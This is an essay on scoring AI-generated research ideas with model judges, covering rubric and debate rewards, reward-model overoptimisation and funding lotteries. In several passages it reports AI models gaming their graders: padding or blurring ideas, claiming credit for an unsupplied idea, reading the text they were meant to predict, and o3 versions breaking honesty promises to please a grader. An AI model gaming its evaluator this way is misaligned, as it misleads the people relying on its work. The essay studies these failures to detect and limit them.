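These results don't show whether the ideas are better or just ones that language models prefer. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, and the three voters may share the reward model's preferences. Scientific Judge was also trained on the abstracts of finished papers, whereas Scientific Thinker's abstracts describe work that nobody has started. Citation data contains few examples of ideas that failed before they became papers.

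A rubric reward replaces the overall judgement with a checklist. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract research goals from published papers and write, for each goal, a reference solution and 15 criteria that a good plan should meet. A second model cut each list to ten criteria and kept the best goal from each paper. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Its criteria included full automation and a way to decide when to stop revising.

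The model in training sees only the goal and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the model from before training grades the plan, with the criteria and the reference solution in front of it. Grading with an answer at hand is easier than planning without one, so even a copy of the same model can give a useful reward. For each criterion, the grader checks seven general guidelines and lists any that the plan violates, for example by being vague or needlessly costly. The criterion counts as met only if that list is empty. Then

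reward = criteria met / total criteria − penalty

A plan loses 1 point if it is longer than 750 words or breaks the required format. A plan that meets six of ten criteria scores 0.6, or −0.4 if it is too long.

Goel and colleagues have the strongest evaluation of the four projects, because 25 machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and expected it to lead to better results in 73%. But they rated it more feasible in only 36% and clearer to carry out in 44%. Nobody ran these plans either, and experts' expectations are weak evidence about results. When Wen and colleagues asked experts which of two research ideas would perform better, the experts did no better than guessing.

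*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to decide whether a proposed idea matches one in a paper that a conference has already accepted, rather than whether the idea is good. The theory is that language models recognise similarity better than novelty. A language model first turns each accepted paper into a research question that doesn't give away the solution, and the model in training proposes an answer. Two copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b then break the proposal and the paper's idea into parts and debate whether the core method is the same. A third copy reads the debate and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

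This reward gives no credit to a good solution that differs from the published one. It is also very strict. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, every idea the judge rewarded was a true match (precision 1.00), but it rewarded only 30% of the true matches (recall 0.30). The perfect precision is weaker evidence than it would be on new examples, because Salimi and colleagues used the same 177 to choose among many versions of the judge. The sample is also small. If about half of the 177 were true matches, the judge rewarded only about 27 ideas, and a judge that is wrong about 5% of the ideas it rewards would make no errors among 27 about a quarter of the time.

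Experts then rated both models' ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained model's ideas averaged 3.43 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the starting model's, and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.93. They scored slightly lower on feasibility, at 3.13 compared with 3.29. Selection may explain part of the novelty gain, because the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it rated most novel, while the starting model had no such step.

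Proposals became less feasible in both studies that used human evaluators, because neither study's reward depended on carrying them out. More elaborate proposals could score well even if they would be harder to finish.

### Why accuracy on human papers may not carry over

A judge's correlation with quality depends on which papers a developer uses to measure it. Suppose a score is the sum of a paper's true value and a bonus for polished style. In this invented example, human papers differ mostly in value, while the drafts that a model writes for one prompt differ mostly in style:

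| | Human papers | Model's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true value | 1 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of style bonus | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correlation between score and value | 0.89 | 0.29 |

Training usually rewards high scores but may also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. If λ is the strength of that penalty and everything follows a bell curve, the best the algorithm can do is to change average value by

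change in value = covariance of value and score / λ

The effect of training on the research's value depends on the covariance between score and value among the model's own drafts. This covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. In the example, value accounts for only 8% of the rise in the score, and style accounts for the rest. If the more polished drafts also tend to be less sound, with a correlation of −0.5 between style and value, the covariance becomes negative. Training then makes the research worse from the start, even though the judge's scores still have a correlation of 0.89 with value on human papers.

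*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study, shows a similar failure in a real model reviewer. The reviewer's scores correlated at 0.50 with human scores on 100 human papers, though that sample left out mid-range papers, which inflates the correlation. Li and colleagues then had an AI system write papers on the same topics as another set of human papers. The reviewer accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones.

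The system filled the machine-written papers with predicted results because running the experiments would have taken too long. Human annotators compared 15 pairs in which the reviewer had most strongly preferred the machine-written paper. They chose the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%. Fifteen pairs are too few to show that people prefer human papers in general, but these annotators didn't share the reviewer's preference.

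The gap in average scores was small, 6.21 against 5.94, but it greatly affected acceptance because the threshold of 6 lay between the two. Writing style could explain most of the gap. When Li and colleagues had a language model polish 40% of the text in human papers, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as the gap itself. The reviewer came from the same model family as the writer, but reviewers from three other families also preferred the machine-written papers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

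More recent AI reviewers are also sensitive to presentation. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 ICLR papers without adding any science, and scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average. The rewritten papers also became more alike. *APRES* (2026) describes a system that revises papers but can't run new experiments, and reports higher predicted impact for strong, borderline and weak papers. Some of these gains may be deserved, because a clearer paper is more useful. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, annotators found that revisions had improved on 81 of 174 problems that rewriting could fix.

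*Style over Substance* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which compared confident and cautious versions of 504 ICLR papers. Both versions were written with instructions to leave the claims and evidence unchanged. All six model reviewers gave the confident versions higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence. Part of the difference may be a penalty for excessive caution, since the cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Either way, training a research model on such a reviewer's scores would teach it to leave out statements of uncertainty, even when the evidence calls for them.

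### Overoptimisation

If a model is trained on a score for long enough, the quality that the score is meant to represent can level off or fall while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in ordinary chat tasks. Human opinions would have been too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the true reward rose and then fell.

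They measured how far a model had drifted from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, and averages it over the trained model's outputs. For a model that used to give 100 answers equally often and now always gives the same one, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that

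true reward = d(a − bd) for best-of-n selection

true reward = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/2b and the gain disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

The two methods cover that distance at very different speeds. If best-of-n peaks at 100 candidates, the first formula implies that it would lose the whole gain at about five million candidates. In reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaks at step 100 would lose its whole gain by about step 270. These figures are extrapolated from fitted curves, but they show why a judge may be unsafe to train against even if it is safe for choosing among candidates.

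Bell-curve errors alone wouldn't have made the true reward fall, so the reward models must have had heavier-tailed errors or flaws that optimisation could exploit. Larger reward models and more training data both helped. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

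Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing K well beyond log(pM) can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. Even with p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it only from 4.5 to 5.4 standard deviations. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this kind of relation explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

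The judge's task is easier in both studies than it would be in research. The model that defined the true reward also labelled the training data, so with enough data a reward model could learn that reward. A research judge learns from reviews or citations instead. More data would improve its predictions of those, but any difference between citations and scientific value would remain.

While developing the reward, Salimi and colleagues saw models exploit their judges. Some ideas became very long, some became vague, and others became highly specific but irrelevant. In one case the model found a way to get credit for an idea it hadn't supplied. This was why they revised the judge so often.

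A developer can correct individual flaws like these, but training may also teach a model a more general habit of working out what its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The habit is hard to observe directly because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same way as one that does what its developers intend.

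They therefore made two copies of each version of o3 and trained them on invented documents. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. According to the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. In a late version of o3, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training.

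This training run did not involve research, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a model that writes papers. It does suggest that fixing a judge's known flaws may not be enough, because a model with this tendency could search for others.

### Detecting and limiting the damage

The clearest warning sign is a growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a judge not used for training. Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the second judge. The frozen training judge's scores kept rising throughout training, but Claude's stopped tracking them after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the weaker training judge. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100 for their main results.

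Separate scores for each guideline revealed a more specific problem that a single overall score would have hidden. The frozen grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less so. The human experts later found the same problem, rating the plans less feasible.

An outside model can't reveal a flaw it shares with the training judge. All six reviewers in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues preferred confident wording, so replacing one with another wouldn't expose a model that had learned to sound confident. Claude also wasn't fully independent, because it had helped choose the criteria. Even the majority vote of three leading models agreed only modestly with the experts about which plans were better (kappa = 0.297). So developers still need people to check a sample of outputs, preferably without knowing which model wrote them.

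Penalizing KL divergence to limit drift has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. The true reward leveled off sooner, but was no higher for the same amount of drift. When Goel and colleagues trained a smaller model, the penalty reduced the share of criteria it met, as graded by Claude, from 29.7% to 23.3%. Both results make sense if the penalty mainly limits how far training goes. It would then protect a developer who can't tell when quality has peaked, but reduce the gain if training would otherwise have stopped before the peak.

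Detailed criteria helped more. In the same experiments, the share of criteria met fell from 29.7% to 20.9% when the grader worked without criteria specific to each goal, and to 19.8% when it did not check the general guidelines. Asking the grader to list a plan's weaknesses first also made it stricter and brought its scores closer to those of stronger models. In Salimi and colleagues' work, breaking each idea into its methods and debating the match raised precision from 0.85 to 1.00.

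They consider false rewards the main cause of exploitation, so they accepted a recall of only 0.30. That is a good trade if false rewards really are zero, but otherwise low recall makes the problem worse. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are good and get an average reward of 0.3, while 1% contain a flaw that always gets a reward of 1. If training multiplies each output's likelihood by exp(reward × t), where t is the amount of training, then

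flawed outputs / good outputs = 0.1 × exp(0.7t)

The flawed outputs start out one-tenth as common as the good ones but outnumber them after t = 3.3. If the judge rewarded every good output, the ratio of flawed to good outputs would stay at 0.1. A developer who makes a judge stricter should therefore check how many good ideas it now rejects, as well as how many bad ones it still accepts.

A length limit addresses only one kind of exploitation. Goel and colleagues added the 750-word cap because plans grew much longer in early training runs, and a longer plan has more chances to satisfy a criterion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length didn't eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

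Reading a model's reasoning can reveal some attempts to please the grader, but it will miss others. In tests designed to provoke such behaviour, the two o3 versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of cases and acted on its presumed wishes in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning. A developer could adapt it by teaching one copy of a research model that reviewers reward bold claims and another that they reward caution, then giving both the same experimental data to write up. If the two copies reported different findings, the developer would know that the model's conclusions depended partly on what it expected reviewers to like.

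## Setting rules for using scores before results arrive

### Running the experiment instead of scoring it

If a quick experiment can test an idea, a developer should usually run it instead of asking a judge to predict the result. By the selection formula, if a judge's scores correlate at 0.2 with true value, picking the highest-scored of 100 candidates gains 0.50 standard deviations. If a rough experiment's results correlate at 0.6 with true value, testing three randomly chosen candidates and picking the best gains as much.

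Judges can also be wrong about a whole class of ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes a test of 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts first scored the ideas from 1 to 10. Then 43 researchers each carried out one idea, randomly assigned from one of their preferred topics, without knowing who wrote it. They could change details such as datasets but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Finally, 58 reviewers, who also didn't know who wrote the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

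| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though with only 43 projects those differences weren't significant. The AI ideas' scores clearly fell much further, however. A developer who ranked the mixed pool by expected effectiveness would have favoured the AI ideas by 1.2 points, but after execution the human ideas scored about 0.7 points higher.

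The reviewers' comments suggest that scores dropped because, before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and scored how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high costs. Changes to the plans explain little of the drop. The researchers replaced an expensive human evaluation with an automatic one for six AI ideas, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

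The early scores were also little help in choosing among the AI ideas. Overall scores before and after execution had a correlation of −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The samples are too small to show that the early scores were useless, since the 95% confidence interval for the AI ideas runs from about −0.48 to 0.32. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence about what current models propose.

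In some areas of AI research, a system can test every idea it generates. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model proposes ideas and turns each into changes to existing code, which the system then runs automatically. The paper tests the system on two problems, training a small language model faster and training another to solve maths problems more accurately. In the first round, the model wrote 50 or 80 ideas. In later rounds, it wrote a mix of variations on ideas that had beaten the original code and ideas meant to be completely different, with a growing share of variations.

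Within ten rounds, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%. The 69.4% was the best of hundreds of results on the same validation questions, so it is probably partly luck. On the other problem, training time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human experts had already got it down to 2.1. The search also beat best-of-n selection with the same number of experiments, presumably because later ideas could build on earlier results.

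Reinforcement learning worked less well, even with real results as the reward. On the maths problems, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. Ideas that failed to run got a reward of zero, so the model learned to propose simple ones that ran reliably. By the end of training on the other problem, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two, up from 51 at the start. Early tests also showed reward hacking, as some ideas let the model being trained see the text it was supposed to predict, until Si and colleagues changed the evaluation code.

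Quick experiments can also mislead. Yang and Shi checked models' claims about neural networks against two tables of results. NAS-Bench-201 covers small image-recognition networks, and 198 of its 1,740 possible claims are true. HPOBench covers different training settings, and 41 of its 296 possible claims are true. In one arrangement, a model designed 100 small experiments and read their results before making its claims. This raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's claims that were true from 90% to 95% on HPOBench, but lowered it from 69% to 50% on NAS-Bench-201. Claude Sonnet's share on NAS-Bench-201 fell from 79% to 45%.

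An experiment is a good substitute for judgement only if it tests the claim itself. When Yang and Shi scrambled the experimental results, only about 19% of GPT-6 Astra's claims on NAS-Bench-201 were true, which shows that the model was using the results. But each experiment changed a single network, while the claims were about averages over many networks. When the results contradicted what Sonnet had expected, only 24% of its claims were true, compared with 56% when they agreed.

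Research also requires deciding which experiments to run, and the best models are now very good at this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test describes an experiment, a second model writes the code and runs it, and the first model uses the resulting report to plan the next experiment. Using the same second model every time separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a processor for training AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to choose experiments under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

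On average, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Models were less good at predicting results without running anything, so even a model that chooses experiments well still has to run them. On 1,173 experiments, the models' predictions closed only about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the smallest error that random variation allows.

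### What a quick result leaves out

The TasteVal tasks all have a clear measure of success, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. Most research questions have neither advantage. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the measure on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see the measure, so the second figure is unfair to the model, and with four tasks the fall isn't statistically significant. The result is still a reason not to assume that the 2.3 for Opus 5.5 applies to problems without a clear measure of success.

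TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer, with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The correct answer in each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred after discussing their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 chose it 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have done barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that people agree 77% of the time. But the correct answers are expert opinions too, and nobody yet knows which proposals will matter.

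Short tests may also favour modest improvements over new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks or the time limit may be responsible. In the execution-grounded study, Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas would also work on larger models or other data, though a larger experiment could settle that. An idea's importance depends on what other people later do with it, so no quick experiment can replace a judgement of importance.

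### Removing weak work and drawing lots for the rest

When there are too many ideas to test, a judge's scores are safest for removing the weakest ones, since human reviewers are better at spotting poor papers than outstanding ones. A developer can then choose among the rest by lottery, as some research funders do. In the simplest partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak applications and the funder draws lots among the others until the money runs out. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major funder to do this, in 2013. Other funders also accept a top group automatically and draw lots only among the middle group. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH could identify the best 20% of applications and choose among them at random or by its own priorities.

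In a lottery with fixed groups, a small difference in score can still greatly change a proposal's chance of winning. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, give an example with eight proposals and two awards. The top proposal wins automatically, and the next two each have a 50% chance of the other award. If one reviewer gives the fourth-best proposal an extra point, it joins the draw, and its chance rises from zero to one in three. Some designs draw lots only between proposals whose ranges of plausible scores overlap. But when these designs were applied to real scores from ICLR, NeurIPS and the Swiss National Science Foundation, changing one review by one point could still move a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

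Their alternative makes the chance rise steadily with the score:

chance of selection = w × score + b, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

The funder chooses w, which sets how much scores matter, and then finds the b that makes the chances add up to the number of awards. Suppose four proposals score 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, there are two awards, and w is 2. Then b is −0.6 and the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. If the second proposal's score rises to 0.5, its chance increases only to 30%, and the third proposal's falls to 70%.

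Goldberg and colleagues prove that when a funder accepts a small share of proposals, no rule equally insensitive to small changes can do much better in the worst case. But they measure success by the scores of the selected proposals. If those scores correlate at 0.2 with the value of the research, choosing proposals that score one standard deviation lower loses just 0.2 standard deviations of value.

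Trials of lotteries have mostly measured who applies and who wins. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a small-grants scheme in the humanities and social sciences that has used a lottery since 2022. About 60% of applications pass a quality check and enter the draw. Applications rose from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage won 17% of awards, up from 11%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%. So their larger share of awards came mostly from the change in who applied, not from the draw treating applicants more equally. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, also found a disproportionate rise in Asian applicants. Without a comparison group, it's hard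 to know how much of this the lottery caused.

UKRI (2025), Britain's main public research funder, compared applicants' characteristics in four rounds of environmental research grants that used partial randomisation with those in four rounds that didn't. With so few rounds, only large differences would stand out.

None of these results shows whether lotteries fund better or worse research. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to see what the grants produced. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used the New Zealand lottery as a randomised trial and followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Because chance decided who won, the comparison can show how funding affected researchers' output, but not whether a panel would have picked better projects.

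A direct trial would need to compare a lottery with a panel. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* outlines one for a British health research programme, with benefit to patients per pound as the outcome. The programme receives several hundred applications a year, which is probably far too few to detect a difference. Suppose scores correlate with results at 0.09 among fundable applications, as they did at NIH, and the funder can afford half of those applications. Choosing by score instead of by lottery would improve the average result by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The trial would need about 3,000 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.

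The same calculation suggests that a lottery among strong applications loses little, though probably something. Wang found that choosing extra ICLR papers by average score gave better citation results than drawing lots. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, supports lotteries but thinks agency staff and politicians find them unpalatable, and *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* mentions the risk to public trust. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* adds that gaps in funding could especially harm large research groups. These last objections hardly apply to an AI system choosing among its own hypotheses, because rejecting a hypothesis doesn't cut off a research group's funding.

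An AI system also has a strong reason to choose varied ideas, since one model's ideas are often alike. Suppose a developer runs 50 experiments and keeps the best result. If the ideas' true values are independent, the best should be about 2.25 standard deviations above average. If all 50 are variations on one approach and their values correlate at 0.5, the best should be only about 1.59 standard deviations above average, because the ideas tend to succeed or fail together. The developer can avoid this by grouping similar ideas and limiting how many are tested from each group.

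### Asking separate questions

A single overall score mixes the chance that an idea will work with how much it would matter if it did. It is better to ask about the two separately and multiply the answers:

expected value = chance of working × value if it works

For example, an idea with a 60% chance of working and a value of 2 has an expected value of 1.2, while a long shot with a 10% chance and a value of 20 has an expected value of 2. A judge who rates soundness and importance from 1 to 10 and adds the ratings might easily give both ideas the same total.

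Novelty also needs its own question. Shahhosseini and colleagues point out that a new idea is arbitrary if it has no scientific value, and that a valuable idea is redundant or adds very little if it isn't new. Model reviewers may not give novelty enough weight unless asked about it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written reviews put too much emphasis on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews did.

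A total can also hide a fall in quality. Yang and Shi had an optimiser rewrite instructions to raise the sum of a model judge's novelty and quality ratings. In 72 earlier runs, novelty ratings were higher when other models estimated that the claims were less likely to be true (a correlation of −0.58 between novelty and estimated likelihood), while quality ratings were higher when more of the claims were true (0.53). The optimiser raised the sum by forbidding the two kinds of claim that were most often true, on the grounds that they were too obvious.

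Yang and Shi then asked GPT-6 Astra to judge the same claims. In all six comparisons, it rated the optimised sets higher for novelty and lower for quality. The total score, out of 20, rose by at most a third of a point, so a developer who saw only the total would have concluded that little had changed.

Separate questions are useful only if the judge gives separate answers. In the ideation–execution study, reviewers' overall scores for the finished projects correlated highly with every other score they gave. A developer should check whether the judge's scores do the same, and can ask each question in a fresh prompt so that one answer doesn't influence the next. The answer about likely effect should be a number, such as the expected gain in accuracy, so that an experiment can prove it wrong.

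### Recording forecasts and running some rejected work

To test a judge's forecasts, a developer has to save them before the results come in, including those for ideas the system rejects. Funders can do this without changing any decisions. Stafford (2026) describes a "shadow experiment", with UKRI as the leading participant, in which agency staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed but nobody acts on the predictions. If staff predict well, funders could send fewer weak proposals to outside reviewers. Success here presumably means winning the grant, so the experiment would test how well staff predict reviewers' judgments, not research results.

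Making forecasts might also help the system doing the research. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it often began to write down numerical predictions and rules for when to stop an experiment. It used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. The model also searched the literature more widely, which may have contributed to any gain.

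A developer can check the forecasts for rejected ideas only by running some of those ideas. The developer should pick them at random, because hand-picked ones, like the poorly scored grants that NIH staff choose to fund, would make the filter look worse than it is. The developer also has to compare their results with those of the ideas that passed, since AlphaResearch's filter looked accurate only because most ideas failed whether the filter accepted or rejected them.

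Testing a small sample of rejected ideas is enough to detect a very bad filter, but not to prove that a filter is good. If a developer tests ten rejected ideas and none of them works, the success rate among all the rejected ideas could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### A plan for 1,000 hypotheses and 50 experiments

Suppose an AI system has produced 1,000 hypotheses and the budget covers 50 experiments. As in the earlier filtering example, 100 of the hypotheses are worth finding, the judge's scores correlate at 0.2 with true value, and both scores and true values follow a bell curve. For simplicity, assume that one experiment reveals a hypothesis's true value.

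1. Decide what result will count as success. Merge hypotheses that make the same claim in different words, and replace any that nobody could test. One AI idea in the ideation–execution study, for example, relied partly on a dataset that didn't exist.
2. Ask models from several different families how likely each hypothesis is to work, how large the effect would be, how new it is and how much it would matter. Save every answer.
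3. Rank the hypotheses by expected value and set aside the lower 500.
4. Run 40 experiments, chosen as in the table below.
5. Use the last ten experiments to test the five best results again, once with a new random seed and once on different data.

| Experiments | How to choose them | Good hypotheses expected |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Highest ranked, with a limit on similar ideas | 3.2 |
| 15 | Lottery among the other 485 in the upper half | 1.9 |
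| 10 | Lottery among the 500 set aside | 0.7 |

The fifth step includes repeats because real experiments are noisy, so the best of 40 results is usually partly due to luck. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts measured how much results varied from run to run and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

The 40 experiments in the fourth step should find about 5.8 good hypotheses, or slightly fewer if the limit on similar ideas excludes some high-ranked ones. Choosing 40 at random would find 4, and running the 40 highest ranked would find about 7.7. So if the judge is as good as assumed, the developer will find about two fewer good hypotheses by using the two lotteries than by running the 40 highest ranked.

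In return, the developer learns much more about the judge. If results rise by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score, the developer can estimate that slope to within about 0.22 from one batch under this plan. Running only the 40 highest ranked would give an estimate to within about 0.84, because their scores are so close together. After four batches under this plan, the margin is about 0.11, which is small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero. A developer who always ran the highest ranked would need nearly 60 batches to reach the same precision.

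For a single batch from a judge with a good record, it makes sense to use all 40 experiments on the highest-ranked hypotheses, with a limit on similar ones. A developer who expects to run many batches should start with the lotteries and adjust as results come in. If hypotheses with higher scores clearly do better, more of the next batch should go to the top of the ranking. If three or more of the ten set-aside hypotheses turn out to be good, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the judge performed as assumed, the developer should stop using the filter until someone finds out why.

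## Judging how far weak scores limit automated research

The plan for 1,000 hypotheses assumed that one experiment reveals a hypothesis's true value. In much of science no quick experiment does that, which is the basis of an argument that automated research will progress unevenly:

1. Research improves when someone picks out the better work and builds on it.
2. In many fields, the outcome that shows which work was better arrives years later.
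3. Until then, the available judges predict that outcome only weakly.
4. Training a research system on a judge's scores amplifies the judge's errors.
5. So automated research will improve more slowly in those fields than in fields where someone can check the answer at once.

Studies of peer review support the third premise. Experiments on overoptimisation support the fourth, but only for systems that train on the scores or use them to select very heavily.

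The second premise comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, though they apply it to AI products. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and were still normal technologies. In slides hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan writes that "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". He argues that models have already learned what they can from the internet, so they now have to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, summarises the obstacles as ones that a company can't remove by buying more chips. Narayanan and Kapoor kept to this position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they argue that people can access AI tools instantly but still need time to put them to meaningful use.

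Applying this to research scores is a further step, but it is reasonable because people often have to use a drug or a theory before they know its value.

The selection formula gives a rough idea of how much weak scores would slow progress. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.2 with true value, the candidate it scores highest out of 100 will be, on average, 0.50 standard deviations better than the mean candidate. That is a fifth of the gain from a perfect judge, so progress would be much slower but would not stop.

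### Replies to the argument

Human science has made enormous progress with the same weak judges. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks people have a pretty good record of evaluating what he calls normal science, such as biology and physics. He is more doubtful about philosophy and forecasting, where he sees much less consensus or clear progress.

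This shows that progress is possible with weak judges, but the argument's conclusion is only a comparison between fields. Human science also never depended on reviewers' scores alone. Many of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 got a second chance at other conferences or in journals. After publication, other researchers try to use a result and may drop it if it doesn't work. An automated system loses this slow sorting if it discards ideas, or trains on their scores, within minutes of writing them.

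Small gains can also accumulate. Suppose a system keeps the winner of each round and writes 100 new candidates based on it. Ten rounds with the weak judge would gain 5 standard deviations, twice as much as one round with a perfect judge. If the true outcome takes five years to observe and a round of scoring takes an hour, using the weak judge is clearly better than waiting.

But this calculation assumes that each batch is as varied as the first. If the new candidates are variations on the winner and their values have half the spread, the judge's correlation with those values falls to about 0.10. Each round then gains 0.13, and ten rounds gain 1.3, about what a perfect judge would gain in one such round. The judge's biases also accumulate, so later rounds can undo earlier gains.

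*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026), published by the company that develops Claude, argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Even if Claude never learned to choose research problems well, each researcher could direct far more of this work than before. The argument is convincing for AI development, but the gains accumulate there because developers test their choices and real results correct the bad ones. Fields where outcomes arrive late lack those results.

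AI labour could supply some of them. According to Anthropic, running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still takes computing power. Models can also check published work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing results catches mistakes in the analysis, but a study with a misleading sample can still reproduce perfectly.

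Repeating an experiment reduces only the errors that change from one run to the next. If a single result correlates at 0.6 with true value and the errors are independent, the average of four runs correlates at 0.83 and the average of ten at 0.92. But if half of the error variance comes from using cells instead of patients, every run shares that half, and no number of runs can raise the correlation above 0.73. More labour also can't shorten a five-year clinical trial to one year.

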